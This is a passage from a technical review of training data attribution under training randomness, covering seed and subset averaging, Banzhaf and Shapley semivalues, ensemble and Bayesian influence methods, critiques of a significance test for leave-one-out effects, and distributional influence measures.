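Averaging over seeds on the full training set ranks D first. Removing D lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.8, an effect of 0.1. Removing C has no effect, because C′ is still in the training set.

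Averaging over half-size subsets ranks C first. About half of the subsets lack C′, and in those C raises the success rate by 0.4, so C's average effect is $0.5\times0.4=0.2$. D's effect is still 0.1.

The ranking also depends on the size of the subsets. If they contain a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, C's average effect is about $0.4(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.12 at the 70% that Feldman and Zhang used but only 0.08 at 80%. C and D swap ranks at 75%.

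Someone who wants to know what deleting C alone would do to the next model should use the average over seeds. The average over subsets is better for finding images that matter as a group, because it accounts for redundancy between them, which the average over seeds does not. A linear datamodel fitted to half-size subsets would give C and C′ a coefficient of about 0.2 each, so it would correctly predict a drop of 0.4 from removing both but wrongly predict a drop of 0.2 from removing only one.

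### Choosing weights that protect the ranking

If a score averages over subsets, somebody has to decide how much each subset counts. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, looked for the weights that best protect the ranking of training examples from noise. They worked on data valuation, which scores an example by its effect on overall performance instead of on one query. Let $U(S)$ be the expected accuracy after training on $S$, and $\hat U(S)$ the noisy accuracy from one or a few runs. A semivalue is a weighted average of the gains from adding $z_j$ to subsets of the other examples:

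$$v_j = \sum_{S\not\ni z_j} c_{|S|}\,\big[U(S\cup\{z_j\})-U(S)\big],$$

where the weights depend only on the size of the subset and add up to 1. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest subset. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives every subset size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power, gives every subset the same weight, $1/2^{n-1}$. Since most subsets contain about half of the examples, it is close to an average over half-size subsets. Feldman and Zhang relate the half-size version of their own estimator to the Shapley value, but the average they describe is the Banzhaf value. It also equals the datamodel coefficient if a fair coin decides whether each example is in the subset and the regression has no penalty.

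Wang and Jia measure robustness by a **safety margin**. Two examples $z_i$ and $z_j$ are $\tau$-distinguishable if, at every subset size, adding $z_i$ gives on average at least $\tau$ more accuracy than adding $z_j$. Now treat $U$ as a list of $2^n$ numbers, one for each subset. The safety margin is the smallest change $\|\hat U-U\|$, measured as the ordinary length of a vector, that can tie or reverse the order of such a pair. Wang and Jia's theorems give

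$$\text{leave-one-out: } \tau,\qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{\tau(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}},\qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\,2^{n/2-1},$$

and show that no semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf. For ten training examples, the margins are $\tau$, $5.8\tau$ and $16\tau$. The cheapest way to overturn a ranking is to disturb the subsets with the most weight, and equal weights leave no especially vulnerable subsets.

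All three margins appear to be too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With leave-one-out, the order of two examples depends on two accuracies, which may differ by $\tau$. Moving each $\tau/2$ towards the other produces a tie, and the length of that change is $\tau/\sqrt2$. The proof counts only one of the two accuracies in each comparison. This error affects every semivalue's margin equally, so Banzhaf still has the largest.

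The Banzhaf margin's exponential advantage is smaller than it looks, because the total noise also grows with the number of subsets. If the accuracy for every subset is off by $s$, the total change has length $s\,2^{n/2}$. After correcting for this growth, the Banzhaf margin covers errors of up to about $0.35\tau$ per subset, however large the dataset, while the error per subset that the Shapley margin covers shrinks as $n$ grows.

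The guarantee applies to exact values, which require training on all $2^n$ subsets. Practical estimates use only a sample of these subsets, and the theorem does not cover the resulting error. The theorem also assumes the worst possible noise, which ordinary training may not produce. Banzhaf shares the largest margin with some semivalues that weight odd and even subset sizes differently, though Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them.

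Banzhaf scores were much more stable in practice. Over five runs with different seeds on CIFAR-10, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Part of the gap probably comes from the estimators. Like Feldman and Zhang's estimator, the Banzhaf estimator subtracts average accuracies, so it uses every trained model for every example. Wang and Jia show that the usual alternatives cannot do this efficiently.

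More stable rankings were not always better. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the training examples in 13 datasets and tried to find them by their low scores. Banzhaf did best on six of the datasets. On a fraud-detection dataset, its F1 score was 0.47, against 0.65 for Shapley. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged.

In 2023, Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, showed that the most robust weights depend on the noise. They considered a family of scores that include each of the other examples in the subset with probability $w$. Setting $w=0.5$ gives the Banzhaf value and $w=1$ gives leave-one-out. In their noise model, each example contributes a random factor with variance $\sigma_0^2$ when it is absent and $\sigma_1^2$ when it is present, and $\kappa$ is the covariance of the two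 factors. If $\kappa$ is smaller than both variances, the most robust choice is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_0^2-\kappa}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2-2\kappa}.$$

Banzhaf is therefore best when the two variances are equal. If the variances are 1.5 and 0.5 with zero covariance, then $w^*=0.75$, which favours the larger, less noisy subsets.

Li and Yu measured ranking consistency on 20 datasets, and Banzhaf tied for first on only one. On a dataset of gas-sensor readings, its rankings correlated at 0.729 between seeds, against 0.959 for $w=0.05$. The comparison favours the weighted family, because Li and Yu chose the best of 21 values of $w$ after seeing the results. They also found that the most consistent weights were often not the most useful. On one dataset, $w=0.8$ gave the most consistent ranking, but $w=0.05$ was best at finding wrong labels. On another, $w=0$ had a consistency of 0.997, but that weight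 scores each example by how well a model does when trained on that example alone.

Changing the measure of performance can also disturb a ranking, as training noise can. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compared Shapley, Banzhaf and a variant of Shapley, and found that Banzhaf rankings changed least when the user switched measures.

### What each extra model adds to an ensemble

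Thousands of retrainings are out of reach for large models, so gradient-based methods average over far fewer. TRAK's ensemble takes two averages over $I$ models and multiplies them:

$$\tau(z)=\Big(\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}\phi_i^\top(\Phi_i^\top\Phi_i)^{-1}\Phi_i^\top\Big)\Big(\frac1I\sum_{i=1}^{I}Q_i\Big).$$

TRAK averages two factors separately across models, then multiplies the averages. A product of averages generally differs from an average of products, so the result does not converge to the expected value of TRAK's score for one model. The difference is the covariance between the two factors across models. Because each model is trained on a random half of the data, TRAK averages over subsets as well as seeds. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, follows an example's effect through the stages of a training run. Its ensembles average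 the resulting scores over runs with different seeds.

For an ensemble that simply averages the scores of $E$ independent members, let $c$ be the noise-to-signal ratio of a single member and $\rho_\infty$ the correlation with expected retrained outputs that an infinitely large ensemble would reach. The calculation that Vary and colleagues use to forecast the LDS of large ensembles then gives

$$\rho_E = \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/E}}.$$

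If $c=3$, for example, one model reaches 50% of the possible correlation, two reach 63%, five reach 79% and ten reach 88%. The second model adds 13 percentage points and the eleventh adds less than one, but each requires another training run, another set of gradients and more storage.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, looked for ensemble members that take less compute to produce. Their first approach uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They trained $I$ models, made $D$ randomly masked versions of each, and combined the scores from all $I\times D$ versions. On small image classifiers, TRAK with dropout and five trained models required 80% less training than TRAK with 25 independent models and had a higher LDS. On a music-generating network, one model with dropout did better than ten independent models.

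Masked versions still need their own gradients, so the basic approach saves no computation in calculating the scores. For TRAK, Deng and colleagues found they could roughly halve this computation by using the masked versions only for $Q$, which needs no gradients.

Their second approach trains one base model and then fine-tunes several small add-ons, called LoRA adapters, on random halves of the data. On the music network, one base model with three adapters had about the same LDS as five independent models. It needed 78% less time to train, 61% less time to compute the scores, and 80% fewer stored parameters.

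These savings come from small experiments with 5,000 training examples each, and the LDS reference was 50 models trained on different subsets, whose outputs contain training noise. Noise reduction also can't fully explain the results, because all the masked versions of a model share its starting weights and data order. If masking only averaged away noise within a run, the differences between runs would remain, and one model could hardly beat ten. Masking must also change the score itself, perhaps by smoothing out quirks of one exact set of weights. An ensemble built from a single trained model may therefore predict retraining well, but it can't be used to estimate how much the score would change in another run.

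### Averaging over weights near one model

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also work from a single trained model, but average over many sets of weights close to it. Their score starts from a probability distribution over weights $w$ that favours low training loss. Write $\ell_j(w)$ for the loss on training example $z_j$ and $\ell_q(w)$ for the loss on the query, and give each training example an adjustable importance $\beta_j$:

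$$p_\beta(w)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,p_0(w)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_j\beta_j\ell_j(w)\Big).$$

Here $p_0$ is a starting distribution and $Z_\beta$ makes the total probability 1. The influence of $z_j$ is the rate at which the average query loss changes with $\beta_j$. Differentiating the logarithm of $p_\beta$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\beta(w)}{\partial\beta_j} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell_j]-\ell_j(w),$$

because the derivative of $-\log Z_\beta$ is the average of $\ell_j$. Multiplying by $\ell_q(w)$ and averaging over $w$ gives the score:

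$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell_q]}{\partial\beta_j} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell_q]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell_j]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[\ell_q\,\ell_j] = -\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(\ell_j,\ell_q).$$

Kreer and colleagues evaluate this at $\beta_j=1$ for every example. Removing $z_j$ means lowering $\beta_j$ from 1 to 0, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $+\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_j,\ell_q)$. If sets of weights that fit $z_j$ well also tend to fit the query well, the covariance is positive and the example helps.

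Sampling from all plausible weights of a large network is infeasible, so the local version sets $p_0$ to a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w^*$, proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2)$. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the samples closer to $w^*$. The algorithm starts at $w^*$ and takes small gradient steps with added noise, while a pull towards $w^*$ keeps it nearby. It records the losses along the way and computes their covariance.

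This avoids inverting the Hessian but stays closely related to influence functions. Near $w^*$, each loss is roughly a constant plus its gradient times the change in the weights, and the changes have covariance $(H_{\text{sum}}+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the Hessian of the summed training loss. The score is then approximately

$$g_j^\top(H_{\text{sum}}+\gamma I)^{-1}g,$$

the influence function with damping $\gamma$. Kreer and colleagues report that their method matches the best influence functions at predicting retraining. It needs no costly preparation, but every sample requires computing the loss on all the training examples being scored, so it suits large models better than large datasets. They also warn that the sampling may be biased in deep networks and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose settings such as $\gamma$.

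The spread of the sampled weights is not the spread between training runs. The user sets its width through $\gamma$, and making $\gamma$ very large shrinks it to almost nothing, however much real runs differ. If someone sampled around the trained models from several runs and pooled the results, the overall covariance would be

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_j,\ell_q)=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Cov}_r(\ell_j,\ell_q)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\ell_j],\,\mathbb{E}_r[\ell_q]\big),$$

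where $\mathbb{E}_r$ inside the last covariance and $\mathrm{Cov}_r$ refer to samples around run $r$'s model, and the outer average and covariance are taken over runs. A local score contains only $\mathrm{Cov}_r$ for one run. Averaging local scores over runs gives the first term but still omits the second.

More samples make the score more precise for that one model. In the invented data, example B scored 21 in run 1 and −11 in run 2. Ten thousand samples around the first model could estimate the 21 very accurately without revealing that another run would give −11.

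## Reporting the variance and testing whether an effect is real

A score averaged over training runs doesn't show that the next run may produce a very different one. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Perspective On Training Data Attribution*, therefore recommend looking at a score's variance as well as its mean, and testing whether the effect can be distinguished from noise. They published the same work at NeurIPS as *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*.

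### The score as a random variable

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a model's weights with a probability distribution. After seeing the training data $S$, this distribution is called the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid S)=\frac{p(S\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(S)}.$$

Here $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible the weights were before seeing the data, and $p(S\mid\theta)$ measures how well they explain the data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, but researchers often treat separately trained networks as samples from it, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Removing $z_j$ shifts the posterior from $p(\theta\mid S)$ to $p(\theta\mid S_{\setminus j})$. The leave-one-out effect $\tau$ compares the losses of one random draw from each posterior, so it has its own distribution, with a mean and a variance.

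The argument doesn't depend on the Bayesian theory. Trained models differ between seeds whether or not they are faithful samples from the posterior.

Nguyen and colleagues consider attribution unreliable when the standard deviation of $\tau$ is larger than its average size, $\mathbb{E}|\tau|$, and useful when it is much smaller. In the invented data, example B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 14. If its scores followed a normal distribution, about 36% of them would be negative. Someone who kept B because of its positive mean would then often keep an example that harmed their model.

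Other researchers see the variation as a nuisance. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) consider people who have a finished model but can't repeat its training. They propose training the model a little further, with and without the example, and averaging the difference over the random choices in the extra training. Every run starts from the same trained weights, so the average doesn't include variation from different starting points. It measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, not how much the example contributed to the model.

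### The mean, the variance and the test

Suppose there are $T$ models trained on all the data and $T$ trained without $z_j$. Write $b_t$ for the query's loss under the $t$-th model of the first group and $a_t$ for its loss under the $t$-th model of the second. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the mean and variance of the effect as

$$\hat\mu=\frac1T\sum_{t}(a_t-b_t),\qquad \hat V=\frac1{T^2}\sum_{t,t'}(a_t-b_{t'}-\hat\mu)^2.$$

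They then run a $t$-test of the null hypothesis that $\tau=0$, using

$$t=\frac{\tau-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat V_s/T^2}},$$

where $\hat V_s$ is the same variance with $T^2-1$ in the denominator instead of $T^2$. Putting in $\tau=0$ leaves the estimated mean divided by what is meant to be its standard error. The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the example had no effect.

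Nguyen and colleagues used $T=50$ checkpoints, five from each of ten training runs, saved after each of the last five passes through the data. In some experiments, each run had its own starting weights. In others, all runs shared the same starting weights and differed only in how the training data was split into batches. They removed an example by setting its weight in the loss to zero, which leaves the other examples in each batch unchanged.

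### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues used tiny datasets so that they could retrain without each training example in turn. The MNIST task had 150 training images and 900 test images from three classes of digit, which makes 135,000 training-test pairs. The CIFAR-10 task had 500 training and 500 test images, which makes 250,000 pairs. A small convolutional network classified about 97% of the MNIST test images correctly, but only about 37% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on both tasks with LoRA.

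The table gives their p-values, averaged over all the pairs in each experiment.

| Network and data | What varied | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, small MNIST | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Convolutional, small MNIST | Batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
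| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |
| Transformer, small MNIST | Batches | 0.786 | 0.369 | 0.365 | 0.093 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Batches | 0.777 | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.522 |
| Convolutional, full MNIST | Starting weights | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.475 | 0.247 |

Researchers usually call an effect significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The average leave-one-out p-values are far above that when the starting weights vary, but fixing the starting weights brought the average on MNIST down to 0.025. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that starting weights are the larger source of variation, and that with fixed starting weights almost every training image consistently influences almost every test image. Even if the test were sound, the second conclusion would hold only for the one set of starting weights they used, because an image might consistently help with one set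 and consistently do harm with another.

P-values did not consistently rise or fall as the training set grew. With varied starting weights on MNIST, the average leave-one-out p-value was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.374 for 180. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger datasets first add noise, because batches can differ in more ways, and that the variance later falls because each image matters less. The average p-value was 0.761 for the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, which doesn't fit a lasting decline, although that figure comes from only 1,000 sampled pairs. A smaller variance need not lower the p-value if the effect shrinks too.

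The evidence that larger models are noisier is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues compare an average p-value of 0.025 for the small convolutional network on MNIST with 0.370 for a version with one more layer. They present both as results from varying the batches, but their appendix lists the second under varied starting weights. With varied starting weights, the smaller network averaged 0.331 on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the two networks were nearly the same, at 0.692 and 0.687. The transformer's high averages do come from varied batches, but it differs from the other networks in more than size. It had already been trained extensively, so it probably learns little from any one of 150 images, and its high p-values may reflect small effects more than large noise.

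### Consistent scores and wrong labels

Nguyen and colleagues call Grad-Cos overconfident because its average p-value on MNIST with varied starting weights was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out. But the test compares each method's mean with zero, and Grad-Cos can have a stable mean for reasons unrelated to leave-one-out. Grad-Cos leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which can vary a lot between runs, and two images of the same digit may have similar gradient directions in every run. A low p-value for Grad-Cos therefore shows that the similarity is consistent, but it isn't evidence that removing the image would change the prediction.

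The gradient-based scores agreed better with another measure, the change in the query's loss after one more training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues explain this as a difference between local and global effects, since one more step changes the finished model slightly while leaving an example out changes all of training. Influence functions and Grad-Dot also correlated strongly with each other, apart from a difference in sign due to their definitions.

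In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence, the score of an example on itself. A mislabelled image often scores high because the other images don't support its label. They counted how many of the wrong labels were near the top of the ranking. This count varied widely across the 50 models, so the result from a single model depends on luck. That is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't show that the variance adds anything, because the alternative they tried ranked images by mean score alone.

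### Matched and unmatched seeds

A test of leave-one-out effects has to take account of whether the runs with and without the example share seeds. Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviations of the two losses between runs, and let $\rho$ be their correlation when both runs use the same seed. The variance of one matched difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_t-b_t)=\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b.$$

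With unmatched seeds the losses are independent and the last term disappears. If both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, the variance of the mean of $n$ differences is

$$\text{unmatched: } \frac{2\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \text{matched: } \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 between paired runs reduces the variance of their difference by 90%. Pairing the runs doesn't change the estimated average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

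Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the same result for comparisons between any two systems and tests it on a simulated economy in which a government learns its own tax policy. Outcomes with and without a universal basic income had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 across 22 shared seeds. In one version, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero with matched seeds (−0.052 to −0.027), but included it when the calculation treated the same runs as independent (−0.097 to 0.018).

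Sharma suggests that the seed mostly determines which of a few kinds of policy the simulation settles on, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the details. Removing one training example could have a similarly limited effect on a network. But training can also magnify tiny changes, as in the short runs that disagreed on about 7% of predictions after a slight change to one weight. If removing an example makes two runs diverge as much as a new seed would, $\rho$ falls to zero and matching doesn't help. A negative correlation would make matching worse than using independent runs.

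*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends pairing, and advises using the same seed in both runs for each source of variation. If one run has one fewer example, the same seed may still produce a completely different order when the program shuffles 149 images instead of 150. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the example's loss to zero instead of removing it.

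### Problems with the test

Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss the problems below, which follow from their printed formulas and published averages.

Their variance compares every model trained without the example with every model trained with it, including models from different seeds. When the square in $\hat V$ is multiplied out and summed over all pairs, the cross terms cancel, leaving

$$\hat V=\mathrm{Var}(a)+\mathrm{Var}(b).$$

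The covariance between paired runs is missing. This matters because the experiments train each set of starting weights both with and without the example.

Suppose three seeds give losses of 1, 2 and 3 with a training example and 1.009, 2.010 and 3.011 without it. The effect is always close to 0.010, and an ordinary paired $t$-test gives a p-value of 0.003. But $\hat V_s$ is about 1.5, almost all of it from differences between seeds, so the printed formula gives $t\approx0.02$ and a p-value of about 0.98.

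$\hat V$ describes how much two independently trained models would differ if only one of them had the example, which is relevant to someone who plans to retrain with a new seed. But it is the wrong variance for testing the mean of matched differences.

Using this formula also weakens the conclusion about starting weights. Varying the starting weights spreads out the losses and increases $\hat V$, even if removing an example has the same effect in every run. Part of the gap between 0.331 and 0.025 may therefore come from the formula.

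The second fault makes the standard error too small. There are $T^2=2{,}500$ differences between the two groups, but they come from only 100 models, and each model appears in 50 of them. If all 100 models were independent, the variance of the mean would be $\hat V/T$. Dividing by $T^2$ instead makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$. A pair with a reported p-value of 0.025 would have a true p-value of about 0.75.

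The 100 models are not independent either, because checkpoints from the last five passes of one run tend to be similar. If their losses have a correlation of $r_c$, then 50 checkpoints from ten runs contain as much information as

$$\frac{50}{1+4r_c}$$

independent models. At $r_c=0.9$ that is about 11, hardly more than the number of runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which measures how much language models' benchmark scores vary, handles this by averaging the last few checkpoints within each run before calculating the standard deviation between runs.

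A sounder test of the same data would start in the same way, with the average loss over each run's five checkpoints. Subtracting the losses of matched runs then gives ten differences $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$, with mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$, and the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{10}},$$

with nine degrees of freedom.

### Why the average p-values are too high

If an example has no effect, a correct test is equally likely to give any p-value between 0 and 1, so the average p-value is 0.5. Real effects can only lower it. But in the appendix of Nguyen and colleagues, 12 of the 18 average p-values for leave-one-out are above 0.5, and one reaches 0.786. Some of this could be chance, because the pairs in an experiment share training runs, but so many high averages suggest that the standard errors were too large.

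The size of the error can be estimated. Suppose that no example has any effect, that the estimated means follow a normal distribution, and that the standard error is $h$ times too large. The average p-value is then

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac1h.$$

An average of 0.692 implies $h\approx1.9$, and 0.786 implies $h\approx2.9$. If some of the effects are real, the error must be larger still.

Leaving out the covariance can make the standard error too large, but dividing by $T^2$ makes it smaller. The printed formula would give a standard error 1.9 times too large only if the losses of matched runs had a correlation of at least 0.994. The usual formula, which divides $\hat V$ by $T$, would do so at a correlation between 0.72 and 0.94, depending on how similar the checkpoints are. This lower range is more plausible, so the code may calculate something different from the printed formula.

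An inconsistency in the paper supports the same conclusion. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with varied batches, the main results give a leave-one-out average of 0.487, but two other tables give 0.623. One of those tables describes the models as separate runs and doesn't mention checkpoints, while the other describes them as runs and checkpoints combined. Most likely, 0.623 comes from the ten final models, 0.487 comes from all 50 checkpoints, and the second of these descriptions is a mistake. That would fit Nguyen and colleagues' finding that including more checkpoints lowered the p-values.

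If so, we can use the two numbers to compare the formulas. If we again assume no real effects, going from 10 models to 50 should lower an average of 0.623 to between 0.18 and 0.37 with the printed formula, and to between 0.37 and 0.62 with the usual one. The reported 0.487 fits only the usual formula.

Missing covariance doesn't fully explain the high p-values. Influence functions had average p-values above 0.5 in seven of nine CIFAR-10 experiments, even though each of their scores comes from a single model, so there are no matched runs whose covariance could be missing. Until someone recalculates the p-values from the individual losses, they are not a reliable measure of how many effects are real.

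### How many runs a test needs

Ten runs are too few to detect small effects, even with a correct test. Let $\delta$ be the average effect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the query's loss between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 0.05 level, the number of runs needed with the example, and again without it, is about

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2},$$

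with $\rho=0$ for unmatched seeds. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

For an effect one tenth the size of the noise, $\delta=0.1\sigma$, this comes to about 1,570 runs in each group with unmatched seeds, or about 157 pairs of runs with matched seeds and a correlation of 0.9. Each image needs its own set of retrained models, but all images can share the models trained on the full data. Testing all 150 images in the small MNIST task would therefore take about 237,000 training runs with unmatched seeds and 23,700 with matched seeds, compared with 1,510 in Nguyen and colleagues' design.

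With ten runs in each group, an effect must be about $1.3\sigma$ to have an 80% chance of detection with unmatched seeds, or about $0.45\sigma$ with matched seeds and a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$. It makes sense to train a few matched pairs first and estimate $\rho$ before deciding how many runs to do.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that averaging over enough runs can recover leave-one-out effects without matching seeds. They trained a small network on a dataset about concrete, with independent seeds for the full and reduced training sets, and compared the average outputs after retraining with the averages their method predicted. The correlation approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. This is fewer than 1,570 because effects much larger than a tenth of the noise can produce a high correlation across examples, even when many of the smaller effects would fail an individual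 test.

The p-value is a poor measure of how noisy an effect is because it depends on the number of runs. With enough runs, any nonzero average effect becomes significant, even for an example as erratic as B. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a larger p-value as greater dominance of noise, but the standard deviation between runs measures the noise directly.

### Trusting only low-noise pairs

Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for low-noise pairs, in which a training example affects a query consistently across runs, and evaluating attribution methods on those pairs. They found some of these pairs in every experiment with a convolutional network but practically none with the transformer. They conclude that attribution can't be used for a task that has no such pairs.

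Some pairs that appear low-noise will be false positives. A correct test at the 0.05 level would flag about 6,750 of the 135,000 MNIST pairs and 12,500 of the 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs even if no training image had any effect. The number in a particular experiment could be far higher or lower because all queries share the same training runs, so their errors are correlated, as Vary and colleagues point out. Finding low-noise pairs in several experiments is weak evidence unless the same pairs recur with new seeds. A stricter threshold would help. Dividing 0.05 by the 135,000 MNIST pairs gives about $4\times10^{-7}$, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but with ten runs, only extremely consistent effects would pass.

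A high p-value doesn't show that an example has no influence. Example B's five scores give a p-value of 0.47 and a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 23, so its average effect could be zero or four times as large as example A's. To conclude that B hardly matters, the team would have to decide how large an effect they can ignore, then collect enough runs for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

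Selecting pairs by their p-values also exaggerates their estimated effects. If the true effect equals one standard error, the estimate has about a 17% chance of reaching significance, and when it does, it is on average about 2.5 times the true effect. An attribution method that predicted the true effect perfectly would then appear to underestimate it. Choosing the pairs with one set of seeds and measuring their effects with another removes this bias.

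New seeds do not make the selected pairs representative. Large, consistent effects may come mostly from near-duplicates and other obvious cases, which might be easy for attribution methods. The selection also leaves out training examples that truly have no effect, so a method could give them high scores without being penalized. A fairer evaluation would include a random sample of pairs, with enough runs to measure their effects.

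Finding low-noise pairs by retraining also uses the compute that approximate attribution methods are meant to save. Nguyen and colleagues found that the standard deviations of influence functions and Grad-Dot correlated well with those of leave-one-out, so the spread of either score over a few models might indicate that a pair is noisy. But the p-values of these two methods correlated poorly with those of leave-one-out, so they did not reliably predict which effects would pass the test after retraining.

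## Predicting how the whole distribution of trained models changes

Nguyen and colleagues measure how much an example's effect varies from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead study how removing the example would change the distribution of outputs that training can produce. For instance, runs might disagree more without the example, even if their average output stayed the same.

An effect that varies a lot between runs doesn't necessarily change the spread of the outputs. Suppose two equally likely runs output 1 and 3 with an example, and 3 and 1 without it. The effect is +2 in one run and −2 in the other, but training still produces 1 and 3 equally often. Write $X$ for a run's output with the example, $Y$ for its output without the example, and $\tau=Y-X$. Then

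$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathrm{Var}(\tau)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,\tau).$$

In the two-run case, the terms on the right are 4 and −4, so the variance of the output doesn't change.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes the distributional approach as making training randomness part of what attribution explains, instead of treating it as a nuisance. It also considers learners whose behaviour affects which data they see later, so removing one example changes the rest of the data, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume a fixed dataset.

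### Three measures of distributional influence

The distributional influence of a training example is the difference between the distributions of a model output over training runs with and without it. There are many ways to measure such a difference, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest three:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{mean influence: } & \mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]\\ \text{variance-increase influence: } & \mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)\\ \text{Wasserstein influence: } & W_2(X,Y)\end{aligned}$$

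$W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally long lists of outputs, we can compute it by sorting both lists, pairing the smallest with the smallest and so on, and taking the square root of the average squared gap.

The invented table below treats four outputs as a complete distribution, so the variances divide by four. J and K are two training examples.

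| | Outputs | Mean | Variance | Mean influence | Variance-increase influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 10 | 2.5 | | | |
| Without J | 10, 11, 13, 14 | 12 | 2.5 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Without K | 4, 7, 13, 16 | 10 | 22.5 | 0 | 20 | 3.2 |

Removing J raises every output by 2 and doesn't change their spread. Removing K triples every output's distance from the mean. Averaging over runs would give K a score of zero, but K has the larger Wasserstein influence. Removing it moves the outputs by 4, 2, 2 and 4, so the distance is $\sqrt{40/4}\approx3.2$, compared with 2 for J.

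For a single numerical output, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared difference in means, plus the squared difference in standard deviations, plus a term for differences in shape. It can therefore detect that outputs have split into two clusters even if the mean and variance haven't changed. But it is never negative, so it can't show whether an example helps or harms, or whether it makes runs agree more or less. Users who care about the direction of the change need the mean or the variance as well. Panda and colleagues instead measure how easily a test could tell the two distributions apart.

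### Shifting trained models instead of retraining them

Measuring any of these influences directly would take many training runs without each example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate them from models trained on all the data:

1. Train several models with different seeds and record each one's output on the query.
2. For each model, estimate its response $r$: how its final weights would have changed if the example had been absent.
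3. Predict the output without the example as $f(\theta)+\nabla f(\theta)^\top r$.
4. Compare the list of predicted outputs with the list of original outputs, using any of the three measures.

If every model's output shifts by the same amount, only the mean changes, so predicting a change in variance requires predicting shifts that differ between models. When the shifts are small, the covariance term in the equation above matters most, so the variance rises if models with high outputs shift upwards more than models with low outputs.

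Each prediction only slightly adjusts an existing model, so this procedure misses cases where removing the example would lead some training runs to a completely different solution.

### Following the effect through training

Unrolled differentiation estimates the response by tracking the example's effect through every training step. Give example $z_j$ a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ in the loss, so that $\varepsilon=0$ keeps it and $\varepsilon=1$ removes it. The response $r_t$ is the rate at which the weights after $t$ steps change with $\varepsilon$, starting from $\varepsilon=0$. If each step uses a random batch of $b$ examples and a step size of $\eta_t$, differentiating the training update gives

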